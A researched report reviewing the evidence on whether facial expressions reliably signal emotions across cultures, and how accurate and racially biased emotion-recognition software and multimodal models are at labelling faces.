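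When Hadza participants described faces in their own words, 65% called the scowl angry and 44% called the smile happy. But they also often called frowning, nose-wrinkled and gasping faces angry, so the word did not distinguish the scowl well from other faces. According to *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a few described wide eyes as looking at something, which may just be a literal description. Barrett and colleagues link such answers to anthropologists' reports that people in some societies think it is hard to know other people's minds and prefer to talk about what others are doing.

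Carlos Crivelli and the anthropologist Sergio Jarillo spent months in two other communities and learned the local languages, partly to avoid working through translators. They tested 68 children and adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea and 36 on Matemo Island in Mozambique. In a deliberately simple task, participants saw six faces and pointed to the person who felt a named emotion. Spanish children of similar ages chose the expected face on 83% to 100% of trials. For happiness, the figures were 58% in the Trobriands and 56% on Matemo. For the other four emotions, they ranged from 7% to 46% in the Trobriands and from 22% to 53% on Matemo.

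The lowest of these figures was for anger. Penn State's *Chapter 9* reports that 91% of the Spaniards chose the scowl, compared with 7% of the Trobrianders, fewer than the 17% expected from random pointing. Another 30% of the Trobrianders chose the gasping face that Westerners associate with fear.

Unfamiliar Western faces might explain some of this. In *Recognizing spontaneous facial expressions of emotion in a small-scale society* (2017), researchers therefore showed 32 Trobriand adolescents five photographs that Ekman had taken of the Fore and published as spontaneous expressions of basic emotions. Barrett and colleagues report that the adolescents did not give the expected emotion words more often than chance, although they did agree on other words. The study used only five photographs, and the "expected" answers were Ekman's own reading of the faces.

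### The gasping face as a threat

In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) followed up the Trobrianders' unexpected choice. In the first of two experiments, 36 adolescents matched faces to emotions and another 36 matched them to social motives, such as threatening someone or asking for help. Both groups could also choose a card for "none of these faces". For anger, 56% chose the gasping face, and for threat, 69% did. Only 6% chose the scowl in each case.

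In the second experiment, the researchers asked 58 Trobrianders and 58 Spaniards which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and 16% the scowl. The Spaniards' most common choice was the scowl, at 47%. A guard who read the gasping face as a plea, as Westerners tend to, could fail to recognize a threat.

The Trobrianders associated the gasp with fear as well as threat. In the first experiment, they chose it for fear more often than they chose any other face. Suttie (2017) reports that Disa Sauter, another emotion researcher, is concerned that Crivelli's findings may not be very consistent. There is some reason for this concern, since all of the adolescents in the first experiment matched the smile to happiness, compared with 58% in the other Trobriand study. The samples were small, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than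 the pattern, which recurred in the second experiment with new participants and a different task.

In *Reply to Crivelli et al* (2018), Kret and Straffon question whether the photographs that Crivelli's team used show a true gasp. Such a gasp, like the one in Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*, has a relaxed mouth that mostly hides the teeth. In the photographs, the corners of the mouth are pulled back and the teeth show. This looks more like the bared-teeth face of other primates, and artists in many societies have given similar faces to threatening figures, from Greek Gorgons to medieval gargoyles. So the Trobrianders' reading of the face as a threat may be less unusual than it first appears, and it fits the 1969 results, in which many Fore called fearful faces angry.

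This reply makes the cultural difference less surprising, but it also weakens the case for a single fear expression. Kret and Straffon acknowledge that the photographs show the standard fear face, and that common research collections label both kinds of mouth "fear". An observer who learns from such a collection may be learning a single category for two signals with different origins.

### What each kind of test can refute

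In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains how both sides can visit remote societies and find support for their views. Ekman mainly wanted to refute the idea that facial expressions are arbitrary conventions, like words. Barrett mainly wants to refute the idea that each emotion concept corresponds perfectly to an inborn pattern of behaviour. The actual correlations are above zero but short of perfect, so they refute both ideas.

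Each side has also used a test suited to the question it is asking. Suppose a researcher tells participants several stories about anger and then asks which of two faces is angry. If the stories never describe a face and participants do better than chance, the link between face and situation cannot be wholly arbitrary. But the researcher has taught them what "anger" means, so the result cannot show that they already had the concept.

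Free sorting, by contrast, is better at testing the strong claim that people everywhere naturally see faces in terms of the same six emotions. If they did, they should sort the photographs into six piles without prompting. When they don't, that is evidence against the strong claim, but a weaker claim of universality could still be true, because people may recognise an expression without finding it the obvious way to sort photographs. Some of the Himba, for instance, first sorted the photographs by who was in them, until the researchers repeated the instructions.

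Byrnes is right about the two extremes, but Barrett told him that he had caricatured the view she opposes and that she also rejects weaker versions of it. It is harder to tell how specific the shared part is. People could match faces to emotions at above-chance rates because they recognise anger, or merely because they can tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones. To distinguish these explanations, a test's wrong answers must name emotions as unpleasant as the right one.

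In some of the 1971 trials, Fore adults chose among only unpleasant emotions, so telling pleasant from unpleasant cannot explain their scores. Shown angry, fearful and sad faces, 87% chose the angry face for the anger story, and 81% chose the sad face for the sadness story. In Burkina Faso, Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins found in 2008 that people chose the expected emotion 47.5% of the time, when chance was 12.5%, but only 30% of the time for fear and 33% for anger. The Hadza, by contrast, succeeded mainly when the faces differed in pleasantness.

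Given this mixed record, it is hard to maintain either that faces mean nothing across cultures or that everyone reads the six standard faces alike. The case that people share a reading is strongest for smiles, although smiles have usually been the only pleasant option. For anger, fear and disgust, the case depends heavily on which society and which task one trusts. *The Universality of Emotion* (Irish, 2025) cites a survey in which 88% of emotion researchers saw compelling evidence for universals in "any aspect of emotion", a wording broad enough for many of Ekman's critics to agree with.

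### The same face in another setting

Most of these experiments show the face without its surroundings. Russell (2017), in *Emotion recognition*, cites studies in which the person's body, the situation or even the set-up of the experiment affected the emotion people saw in a face. Crivelli's team cites an example in which Westerners, too, saw the gasping face as a threat when they learned that the person was in a situation that would make someone angry. Barrett and colleagues report similar shifts for other faces. After hearing a suitable story, people called a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled" and a wide-eyed one "hopeful".

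The setting can also change how people respond to a face. In one experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, participants played a game in which they and a computer-generated character could each cooperate or compete. The character always copied the participant's last move. Participants cooperated less when it smiled after competing than when it smiled after cooperating, presumably because a smile after a hostile move looked like gloating.

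In *Verbal instructions override the meaning of facial expressions*, researchers told participants which faces signalled that they might receive an electric shock. Participants found smiling faces that signalled a shock just as unpleasant as angry ones. Their bodies reacted equally strongly to the threat with either face, and the reactions switched when the researchers reversed the instructions. This shows that people can learn to take a face as a warning, which is different from judging what emotion the person feels.

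Experiments like these often pair a face with a situation that suggests a different emotion. In everyday life the two probably agree more often, as when someone smiles while opening a present. An observer who relied on the face alone would then usually reach the same answer as one who also knew the situation. That observer is most likely to go wrong when the two conflict, as when a patient smiles while hearing bad news.

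## Do people make the expected face when they feel the emotion?

To test whether angry people scowl, psychologists run production studies, which record what people's faces do during an emotion. Agreement among observers cannot show this. Production studies are more relevant to detection than observer studies, but researchers have run fewer of them.

### Inducing an emotion and coding the face

In a typical laboratory experiment, a camera records a participant's face while they look at something meant to provoke one emotion, such as a disgusting photograph or a sad film scene. The participant then rates how sad, angry or amused they felt, and a coder uses FACS to note which facial movements occurred. Finally, the researcher calculates how closely the expected movements went with the emotion.

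Studies commonly report the result as the proportion of emotional episodes in which the expected face appeared, or as the correlation between how strongly people felt the emotion and how strongly they made the face. The correlation can be clearly positive even if nobody makes the complete face, for example if mildly annoyed people lower their brows a little and furious people lower them a lot.

Electrodes on the skin can pick up muscle contractions too small to see. Barrett and colleagues found 123 studies that used them, but most recorded from six muscles or fewer, and none followed people through everyday life.

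### How often the expected face appears

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) ran three meta-analyses of production studies on the six standard emotions. Each meta-analysis used a different measure.

| What they measured | Average across emotions |
| --- | --- |
| How often the complete expected face occurred with the emotion, as coded with FACS | .13 |
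| How often the complete face or part of it occurred with the emotion, as coded with FACS or another system | .23 |
| The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the expected face | .30 |

In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett reads the first figure, .13, as a proportion, meaning that 87% of almost 4,000 participants in 69 experiments did not make the complete face. By Barrett and colleagues' thresholds, .13 is no support for the common view, and .23 and .30 are weak support. The link between emotion and face was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Results also differed between samples, which suggests that something besides the emotion affects whether the face appears.

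Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier version of the analysis, from 2018, which covered 47 studies and 3,599 participants and gave similar results. The average proportion was .19 and the average correlation was .32. The correlation is not really in dispute either, since it falls within the range that Keltner and Cordaro accept.

### Is that a large effect or a small one?

Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal". Witkower, Rule and Tracy disagreed in a 2023 comment, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. They compared the averages, which they did not dispute, with other findings in psychology. They calculated that the link between emotion and face was as much as 50% stronger than social psychology's average effect. It also exceeded 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses had reported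 for personality and social psychology.

They also argued that the true link is stronger than the averages suggest, because Durán and Fernández-Dols had left some relevant studies out of their main analyses. Some of these studies followed the same person through changes in feeling. That design can matter a good deal because people differ in how much their faces move. An angry person with a still face may scowl less than a calm person with a lively one, so comparing different people can hide the link. Durán and Fernández-Dols left other studies out of the main analysis of happiness because those studies had measured amusement.

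The omission of amusement probably lowered the figure for happiness. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reviewed laboratory experiments and found that amusement was closely linked to smiling in several of them. For other positive emotions, the link was only low to moderate. Adding amusement would therefore raise the average, but the higher figure would be a poor guide to whether a proud or contented person smiles.

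Barrett replied to the comment in a footnote to *Context Reconsidered*, objecting that Witkower and his co-authors treat an effect above chance as if it were strongly reliable. Effects of this size leave plenty of room for error when someone infers one person's emotion from their face, regardless of how large effects in social psychology usually are.

Much of this dispute is about the word "reliably". Witkower, Rule and Tracy use it to mean that the link between the emotion and the expected face is real and turns up consistently across studies. Barrett uses it to mean that the face appears most of the time when the emotion is present. The data support only the first claim.

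A rough calculation shows how both can hold. Suppose that anger and scowling correlate at .30 and that both follow a bell curve. A person who scowls more than the typical participant will then be angrier than the typical participant about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That improvement is of little use for judging one person, but it can be useful when averaged over many people. A film studio that showed two versions of a comic scene to several hundred people each might learn which version was funnier from how much each audience smiled on average.

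The link also matters to theory. If only convention connected faces with emotions, it would be hard to explain why people in laboratories make the expected movements as often as they do. But a theory about where expressions came from can be right even if most angry people are not scowling.

### Where the 35% figure comes from

Newspaper readers are more likely to have seen a figure for anger alone, which has changed over the years. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* puts the figure at 30% for adults in urban cultures. In *Context Reconsidered* (2022), Barrett gives about 35%.

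She takes the 35% from the meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols and mentions that a study of photographs of actors found a similar result. The 25% matches the top of the range for individual emotions in the 2018 version of the analysis, so the figure probably rose as the analysis changed.

The 35% figure includes partial scowls, in which only some of the expected movements appear, so the rate for the full expression shown on posters and in test photographs is presumably lower. The figure also doesn't measure how likely a scowling person is to be angry.

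Barrett writes that in the 65% of cases where angry people did not make the expected face, they expressed anger with different facial movements. The percentage alone does not show this, because some of those people may have kept their faces still. A camera looking for other signs of anger might find them in a face that moves differently, but it would find none in a still face.

### Weak feelings and hidden faces

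In the experiments Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed, surprised and disgusted people made all or part of the traditional face in only a minority of cases. Basic emotion theorists can answer that the emotion was too weak or that the person held the expression back, but Reisenzein and colleagues concluded that neither explanation seemed able to account for the missing expressions.

This is a problem for the view that a strong enough emotion will show on the face if nothing suppresses it. However, Reisenzein and colleagues had very few studies of sadness, anger and fear, the emotions that matter most for safety. The studies of anger and fear suggested a weak link between feeling and expression, while one on sadness suggested that the link may be strong in particular situations. It is hard to frighten or enrage volunteers ethically, so laboratories may never produce good evidence about terror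 or despair.

### The Duchenne smile and the problem of specificity

People designing a detector also need to know how often the expected face appears without the emotion. Durán and Fernández-Dols did not estimate this because most of the original studies had not reported it, probably in part because measuring it takes more work. To test whether anger produces scowls, a researcher can make people angry and count the scowls. To measure specificity, the researcher must also count scowls among people who are sad, frightened, bored or doing mental arithmetic, and FACS coding is slow.

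Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were not happy deliberately produced Duchenne smiles, the supposed mark of real enjoyment. They also cite research that found people often make this smile to show submission or friendliness.

George Bonanno and Dacher Keltner found an odder example in 2004, when they recorded people talking about events in their lives. According to *Measuring and Manipulating Emotions*, another chapter of the Penn State textbook, participants made sad faces when they talked about loss and angry faces when they talked about injustice, as basic emotion theory predicts, and these expressions matched the feelings they reported. But they showed Duchenne smiles and laughed when they talked about injustice, but not happiness or pride. A system that treated raised cheeks as a sign of well-being could have scored someone describing a grievance as happy.

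Some of the few detailed figures on specificity come from research on infants. Barrett and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which Bennett, Lewis and a colleague filmed about 150 one-year-olds in situations meant to provoke different emotions. When an adult held the infants' arms down, which should make them angry, 24% made the expected angry face, 54% made the face that is supposed to show surprise, and 25% made the face for joy. When a masked stranger approached, 13% looked afraid by the standard codes and 37% looked joyful.

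Infants cannot say what they feel, so these results have more than one explanation. Some of the infants may have enjoyed the mask, and an infant whose arms suddenly stop moving may well be surprised. Linda Camras and her colleagues dealt with part of this problem by asking observers to judge infants from their body movements. They restrained the arms of 11-month-olds in the United States, China and Japan, and also showed them a growling toy gorilla head. The observers could tell fear from anger by the infants' bodies, but the infants' faces moved the same way in both situations.

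Some infant facial expressions may not express emotion. Newborns raise their brows when they open their mouths, which gives them the standard surprised face even when nothing surprising has happened. They draw their brows together at a slant, as in the standard sad face, when they are trying to lift their heads.

### Judo winners, medallists and families at home

A film clip shown in a laboratory is arguably a poor substitute for an event that matters to the person, so Carlos Crivelli, Pilar Carrera and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols studied the faces of judo fighters who had just won a contest. In their first study, 8 of 55 winners produced a Duchenne smile, all while interacting with someone. In the second, 25 of 119 winners produced one. Interaction with the audience predicted the smile better than the happiness fighters later reported having felt.

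Fernández-Dols had seen the same pattern among Olympic medallists in 1995. They smiled when they faced the crowd from the podium, but not when they waited behind it or turned towards the flag, although they were presumably happy throughout. Barrett and colleagues contrast the judo results with a 2006 study by Matsumoto and Willingham, in which people made the expected faces in a real-life setting, and conclude that such observations do not replicate well.

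These results fit Fridlund's view that people smile to communicate with others rather than because of a feeling. The comparison between audience and happiness is weak evidence, however, because every fighter in the sample had just won, so their happiness may have varied too little to predict anything. The low rate of smiling is stronger evidence, since people who have just won a fight ought to be very happy.

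*How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026) notes that company changes what people feel as well as what they show, so a broader smile in front of a crowd may reflect greater happiness. It also notes that people often show positive emotions more strongly in company and negative ones less strongly, while some expressions do not change. If company tends to mute negative expressions, someone in distress may look calmer in front of others than when alone.

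At home, children may express anger more often with their voices than with their faces. Barrett and colleagues describe a study in which researchers filmed families over four days and picked out situations likely to make a child angry, such as squabbles with siblings or a parent's refusal. Children raised their voices in 42% of these situations and whined in about 21%, but scowled in only 16%. The researchers suggested that the children used the signals that got a response, since a parent can ignore a scowl more easily than a whine.

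In 2019, Barrett and colleagues could not find any study that had measured people's spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies. Claims that people everywhere make the same faces therefore rest mostly on informal observation, posed expressions and studies of how people label photographs.

### What people born blind do with their faces

People who have never seen a face cannot have learned expressions by sight, so psychologists have studied them for evidence that expressions are inborn. A 2017 review by Dannyelle Valente and colleagues covered 21 studies published since 1932. The eight oldest reported that blind people spontaneously made the expected faces, but relied largely on the impressions of researchers or their assistants. In the 13 published since 1980, researchers filmed participants and coded their facial movements.

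The newer studies suggest that blind and sighted people move their faces in similar ways during an emotion. Nikolic and colleagues take this as evidence that at least some parts of expression do not depend on having watched others. They draw a parallel with the voice, since hearing people can recognise many of the emotional sounds deaf people make. Barrett and colleagues reply that blind people can learn about expressions by hearing others describe them.

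Learning from descriptions doesn't adequately explain why blind people's facial expressions resemble those of sighted people. Barrett and colleagues themselves report that blind participants were worse than sighted ones at deliberately posing the standard faces for negative emotions. If descriptions had taught blind people what to do with their faces, that learning should have helped them pose too. The more natural reading is that people need little visual experience to move their faces as others do, but do need it to learn the conventional poses.

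This supports the idea that facial expressions are partly inborn, but it doesn't mean that an observer can identify a person's emotion from their face. In the newer studies, blind and sighted people made the expected faces with weak reliability at best, and neither group made each face only for its expected emotion.

### Posed faces and spontaneous ones

Sighted people's posed expressions also differ from the ones they make when they feel an emotion. Researchers have asked students in Canada and Gabon, and others in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States, to show how they would express various emotions. In these studies, Barrett and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence of a common pose for anger, fear and surprise, and weaker evidence for happiness, disgust and sadness.

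The order changes when people feel the emotion rather than pose it. In the meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols, surprise had the weakest link with its expected face and disgust had the strongest, even though surprise has one of the most consistent poses and disgust one of the less consistent. People seem to know a conventional face for surprise that they seldom make when something surprises them. Barrett and colleagues suggest that poses may reflect people's beliefs about expressions, and that the brain uses partly different circuits for deliberate and involuntary movements.

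Even among the Fore, only some posed emotions were easy to recognize. Ekman asked them to show how their faces would look if they were the person in a story, then showed videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger, 46% for disgust, 27% for surprise and 18% for fear, which is about what guessing would give.

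Posed faces are also easier to classify. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* reports an automated analysis of 3,812 recordings. Posed faces were closer to the standard configurations than spontaneous ones, and expressions closer to the standard were easier to classify. Human observers also judged the posed faces more accurately, but found them less natural. In *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions*, Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) also found that people judge the two kinds of face differently.

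Dawel and colleagues add that many standard research photographs do not look genuinely emotional to viewers, so they doubt that such photographs show how people respond to expressions in daily life. They urge researchers to use the sets of spontaneous and naturalistic faces that now exist instead.

A University of Kansas study suggests that the standard faces are unusual in ordinary life. KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research*, published in November 2026, reports that Katie Hoemann, Jeffrey Girard and their colleagues searched monthly, hour-long home recordings of infants between 6 and 17 months old for exact matches to the configurations that basic emotion theorists have proposed. Infants rarely saw full faces. When they could see one, the happy face was the most common match, but it appeared only 12% of the time.

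A British study of parents and infants at home, *Longitudinal associations between parental mental health and the duration of visual attention*, also found that "face not visible" was the most common code for facial expression, and that disgusted and sad faces were rare.

The Kansas result makes it unlikely that infants learn about emotion mainly by seeing the standard faces repeatedly. It is weaker evidence about whether adults make those faces when they feel the emotion, because we can't tell from the recordings what the adults felt. Parents who are seldom frightened or furious around a baby would seldom make those faces, whichever theory is right. Requiring an exact match is also a strict test, as suggested by the increase from .13 for complete faces to .23 when partial ones are included.

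### Feeling and expression as separate processes

In a 2026 issue of *Philosophical Transactions B* on how people and animals produce expressions, Lee and colleagues review 49 neuroscience articles. They conclude that emotional experience and expression are at least partly separable, and that control systems in the front of the brain regulate how much of an experience shows on the face. In their introduction to the issue, Nikolic and colleagues infer from this that expressions are not a direct readout of an internal state.

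In the same issue, Ralph Adolphs, one of Barrett's co-authors on the 2019 review, describes emotion as a "fan-in/fan-out" system. Many signals from the senses and the surroundings feed into one emotional state, which then produces many coordinated responses. Someone walking home at night might hear footsteps, notice that the street is empty and remember a warning. These combine into a state of fear, which may quicken the heart, lengthen the stride, turn the head and widen the eyes.

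The model combines ideas from both camps. It keeps a central state that organises the responses, as basic emotion theorists expect, but the face is only one of many responses and can vary with the context. If the responses are coordinated, several together should reveal more than the face alone, though the model includes no estimate of how much more.

Adolphs also argues that expressions may be largely independent of conscious feeling. This lets him attribute emotional states to infants and animals without deciding whether they feel anything. It also makes it harder to check faces against self-report, because a face may reflect a state that the person has not noticed.

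The evidence is clearer for general distress in infants. Greenwood and colleagues, also in the 2026 issue, compared infants' sounds with their heart rates in day-long home recordings. Crying was most consistently associated with high bodily arousal, while early speech-like sounds were only loosely associated with it. This agrees with the conclusion of Barrett and colleagues that infants' faces, considered together with their voices and movements, reliably signal distress but do not show whether the infant is angry, afraid or sad.

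## What does emotion-recognition software measure, and how well does it work?

Emotion-recognition software typically takes a picture or video of a face and outputs an emotion word. Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues describe three steps in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (2020). First, the program finds the face and follows it from frame to frame. It then locates landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth, and measures how they move. Finally, it assigns the pattern to a category, usually one of the six standard emotions.

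Some programs estimate which action units are present before choosing an emotion. Others use a neural network that learns from the whole image, without anyone specifying which features matter. Some programs output numbers for valence and arousal instead of a word, so they might rate a face as showing a very unpleasant and highly agitated state without choosing between anger and fear.

A program that outputs an emotion word usually scores every option and reports the highest. The score reflects how closely the face resembles the pictures given that label in the training data, so its meaning depends on who did the labelling. A score of .90 for "happy" does not mean there is a 90% chance that the person is happy.

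### Who labels the faces?

In the experiments behind basic emotion theory, people looked at a photograph of a face and chose an emotion word from a short list. Campolo, in *Labels and Emotions*, points out that this design translates directly into a machine-learning task, with the program in the participant's place. Campolo traces the connection to a 1992 workshop where Ekman, who wanted to speed up FACS coding, met computer scientists. The computer scientists described how a neural network could learn to label a face from the brightness of 900 pixels, but they had no large collection of labelled faces to train it on.

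Researchers have since built such collections, mostly from the internet. AffectNet has about 300,000 hand-labelled images and RAF-DB has about 30,000. For both, researchers searched the web for pictures of faces and had people label them. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) point out in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* that this makes it impossible to be certain that the person pictured felt the emotion on the label.

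Suppose ten annotators label a photograph of a woman with raised brows and an open mouth. Five choose "surprise", three choose "fear" and two choose "happiness", so the photograph is given the most common choice, "surprise". If the woman was actually delighted to see an old friend, a program would still be marked right for "surprise" and wrong for "happiness". A perfect score on a thousand such pictures would show only that the program could predict the label annotators choose most often.

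Annotators often disagree. Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026), in *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, cite an average agreement of about 60% between AffectNet's annotators. Jamróz and colleagues give several reasons. Annotators must pick one emotion even when a face suggests a mixture, and a single picture may not show whether someone is surprised or afraid. Annotators also lean towards negative emotions such as anger when a face is ambiguous or the picture is poor.

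Other collections define emotions by facial movements. *EmotioNet Challenge* (Benitez-Quiroz, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2017) lists the action units that made up each of 16 emotion categories in a competition that year. A face with the lip corners pulled up and the lips parted counted as happy. A program can do well on such a test by detecting the right combination of movements, whatever the person was feeling.

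### How well does software detect facial movements?

Detecting a facial movement is the easiest of these tasks to check, because a trained coder can look at the same picture. Barrett and colleagues report that several methods exceed 90% accuracy on laboratory images, in which the face is well lit, unobstructed and turned towards the camera.

Accuracy can be misleading when a movement is rare. If 5 faces in 100 have a wrinkled nose, a program that never detects a wrinkled nose will be 95% accurate. Researchers therefore also report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct, another name for positive predictive value) with recall (the share of real cases that the program finds, another name for sensitivity):

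F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and the program that never detects a wrinkled nose gets 0.

The EmotioNet competition tested whether software could detect 11 action units in pictures from the internet. Expert coders had labelled about 22,000 test images, which the competitors could not see in advance. The winning program had an accuracy of 82.2% and an F1 score of .64. A standard neural network that the organisers ran for comparison was slightly more accurate, at 82.8%, but its F1 score was only .39. Low resolution and small obstructions made little difference, but programs did worse when the head was turned away from the camera.

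The competition's other task was to recognise the 16 emotion categories. The best program was 94.1% accurate, but its F1 score was .255. Accuracy was averaged over 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the face was happy. Each face belonged to only one category, so a program that answered "no" every time would also have been about 94% accurate. Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues concluded that software could not yet do either task reliably outside the laboratory.

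Later competitions used video of people in everyday settings, which was also hard to classify. In a 2020 contest on eight action units, the best F1 score was .31, according to *Multi-label Learning with Missing Values using Combined Facial Action Unit Datasets* (2020). For emotional expressions in the same kind of video, *EmotiEffNet Facial Features in Uni-task Emotion Recognition in Video at ABAW-5 competition* (2023) lists F1 scores from .23 for a baseline program to .40 for one of the best. These contests used different material from EmotioNet, so the lower scores don't mean the software had got worse.

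### What happens when the photographs change?

Developers usually train a program on most of a collection and test it on the rest. Jamróz and colleagues came closer to real use by training three leading programs on each of three collections of everyday photographs (AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW), then testing every version on all three collections. The table gives the percentage of faces for which the best program, POSTER++, matched the label.

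| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AffectNet | 67 | 75 | 54 |
| RAF-DB | 49 | 92 | 52 |
| ExpW | 42 | 77 | 73 |

A developer who trained and tested POSTER++ on RAF-DB could advertise 92% accuracy, but a customer whose pictures resembled those in the other two collections would get about 50%.

Some of that drop occurs because RAF-DB is an easy test. Versions of POSTER++ trained on AffectNet or ExpW scored higher on RAF-DB than on their own training collections. Comparing versions on the same test removes this effect. On every test, the versions trained on a different collection scored 15 to 25 percentage points lower than the version trained on the matching one.

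Jamróz and colleagues attribute the problem partly to labelling. Each dataset's creators labelled faces by their own conventions, so the average "sad" face differs between datasets. When trained on RAF-DB, POSTER++ tended to confuse surprise with fear on AffectNet, and sadness with disgust or a neutral face. When trained on ExpW, which has many neutral faces, it labelled too many AffectNet faces neutral.

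AffectNet's annotators agreed with each other 60% of the time. The comparison is rough, but the program's 67% score suggests that it matches the labels about as well as one annotator matches another. Scores above that level may mostly reflect the labelling habits of one group of people.

The photographs may also be less natural than developers assume. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) judged that 46.5% of 381 images from AffectNet and 35.3% of 380 from RAF-DB were posed. They counted an image as posed if it showed a recognisable actor in a scene, a plain studio background, someone looking straight at the camera under bright artificial light, or a smile without raised cheeks.

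These percentages are estimates. Raised cheeks are an unreliable sign of a sincere smile, so the smile test will misclassify some images. Khan and Stinson also sampled equal numbers of each emotion, although happy faces are far more common in both collections. Still, actors and studio portraits are clearly common in pictures that are supposed to show everyday life. Programs trained on these pictures may do worse on people who are not posing.

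### Can multimodal language models read faces?

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can label the expression on a face without special training. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 11,072 faces from four standard collections. The models chose from a list of seven or eight labels, so random guessing would have been right 12.5% to 14.3% of the time.

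Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, matching 61.6% of the labels. It did much better on RAF-DB (73%) than on AffectNet (48%). Most models scored above 80% for happiness, but the highest score for fear was 42.5%, and several models scored below 10%. Bigger models were not consistently better. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse overall than Flash, and an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model InternVL3 beat a 78-billion-parameter version.

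OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only 23%, mostly because it kept answering "neutral". Zhang and colleagues think it could not extract enough information from blurry images. That may be part of the reason, but GPT-5 also scored 23% on RAF-DB, where many other models scored above 70%. A model that had learned to avoid guessing people's emotions would produce similar results, so the score is weak evidence of how much information GPT-5 could extract from the images.

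Zhang and colleagues then trained a small open model further on up to 360,000 labelled faces, after which it outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Practice on this kind of picture therefore matters more here than general ability. Some of the gain may come from learning how annotators use the labels, as happens with specialised programs. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may score higher, but scores on these collections would still measure agreement with annotators' opinions.

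### How do commercial products compare with people?

Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial programs on 937 short videos and asked 14 people to label the same videos. About half of the videos showed people posing an emotion on instruction, and the rest showed students reacting to scenes from films and television.

| Who or what labelled the videos | Expected label chosen (%) |
| --- | --- |
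| Human observers | 72 |
| Facet (Emotient) | 62 |
| FaceReader (VicarVision) | 57 |
| EmotionRecognition (Neurodata Lab) | 57 |
| FaceAnalysis (Visage Technologies) | 55 |
| Cognitive Services (Microsoft) | 53 |
| Affdex (Affectiva) | 50 |
| EmotionalTracking (MorphCast) | 49 |
| FaceVideo (CrowdEmotion) | 48 |

The best two programs came close to the human observers on the posed videos. Most of the programs did worse on the spontaneous ones, though still better than chance. Dupré and colleagues suggest that developers had trained their software mainly on posed faces, which are more uniform.

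The database's creators chose the spontaneous videos from recordings and labelled them using their own judgement. People and programs therefore scored a point for agreeing with the creators, whether or not the label matched what the person in the video felt. The spontaneous set also included only 3 videos of anger and 13 of fear, compared with 196 of happiness, so it provides very little evidence of how well the products recognise spontaneous anger or fear, which matter more for detecting distress.

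Software can recognise facial expressions better than people do under easier conditions. In *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions*, FaceReader recognised standardised expressions better than human raters did, but products from Microsoft and Face++ did worse.

Software is much worse at recognising subtle expressions than intense ones. Dupré and colleagues cite an experiment with CERT, the program from which Facet developed. CERT recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones, while people's scores fell from 88% to 79%. A product that does well on standard photographs could therefore miss a subtle expression that a person would notice.

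These products have also changed since the tests. Apple bought Emotient, the maker of Facet, and stopped selling Facet, the top-scoring program, before Dupré and colleagues published their results. Microsoft withdrew emotion inference from its Face service in 2022. The scores in the table are for specific old versions, so a buyer today would need new tests, preferably on people and settings like their own.

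### Does the software treat people of different races alike?

The programs in the EmotioNet competition worked about equally well for men and women and across ages. Tests of other software have found differences by race.

For *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through Face++ and Microsoft's service. Both gave Black players higher scores for negative emotions than they gave white players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when both smiled equally. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when expressions were ambiguous, but this difference disappeared as the players' smiles widened.

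Writing in The Conversation, Rhue reports that Face++ scored Black faces as twice as angry as white faces on average, and that Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous. In one pair of photographs, Face++ detected that both players were smiling, but it rated the Black player, Darren Collison, as almost as angry as he was happy, and far angrier than the white player, Gordon Hayward. Nobody knows what the players felt, but the difference is hard to attribute to their expressions when their smiles are similar.

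Khan and Stinson found a similar pattern in two research programs, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB. They counted how many of the faces that the programs had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were smiling. The share was 23% for faces that observers had classed as white, 33% for Black faces, 35% for Indian faces, 36% for East Asian faces and 38% for Southeast Asian faces. For Latino and Middle Eastern faces, the difference from white faces was not statistically significant.

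The pattern was more widespread for expressionless faces, which made up 33% of the negative labels for white faces and 42% to 54% for every other group. All of these differences were significant.

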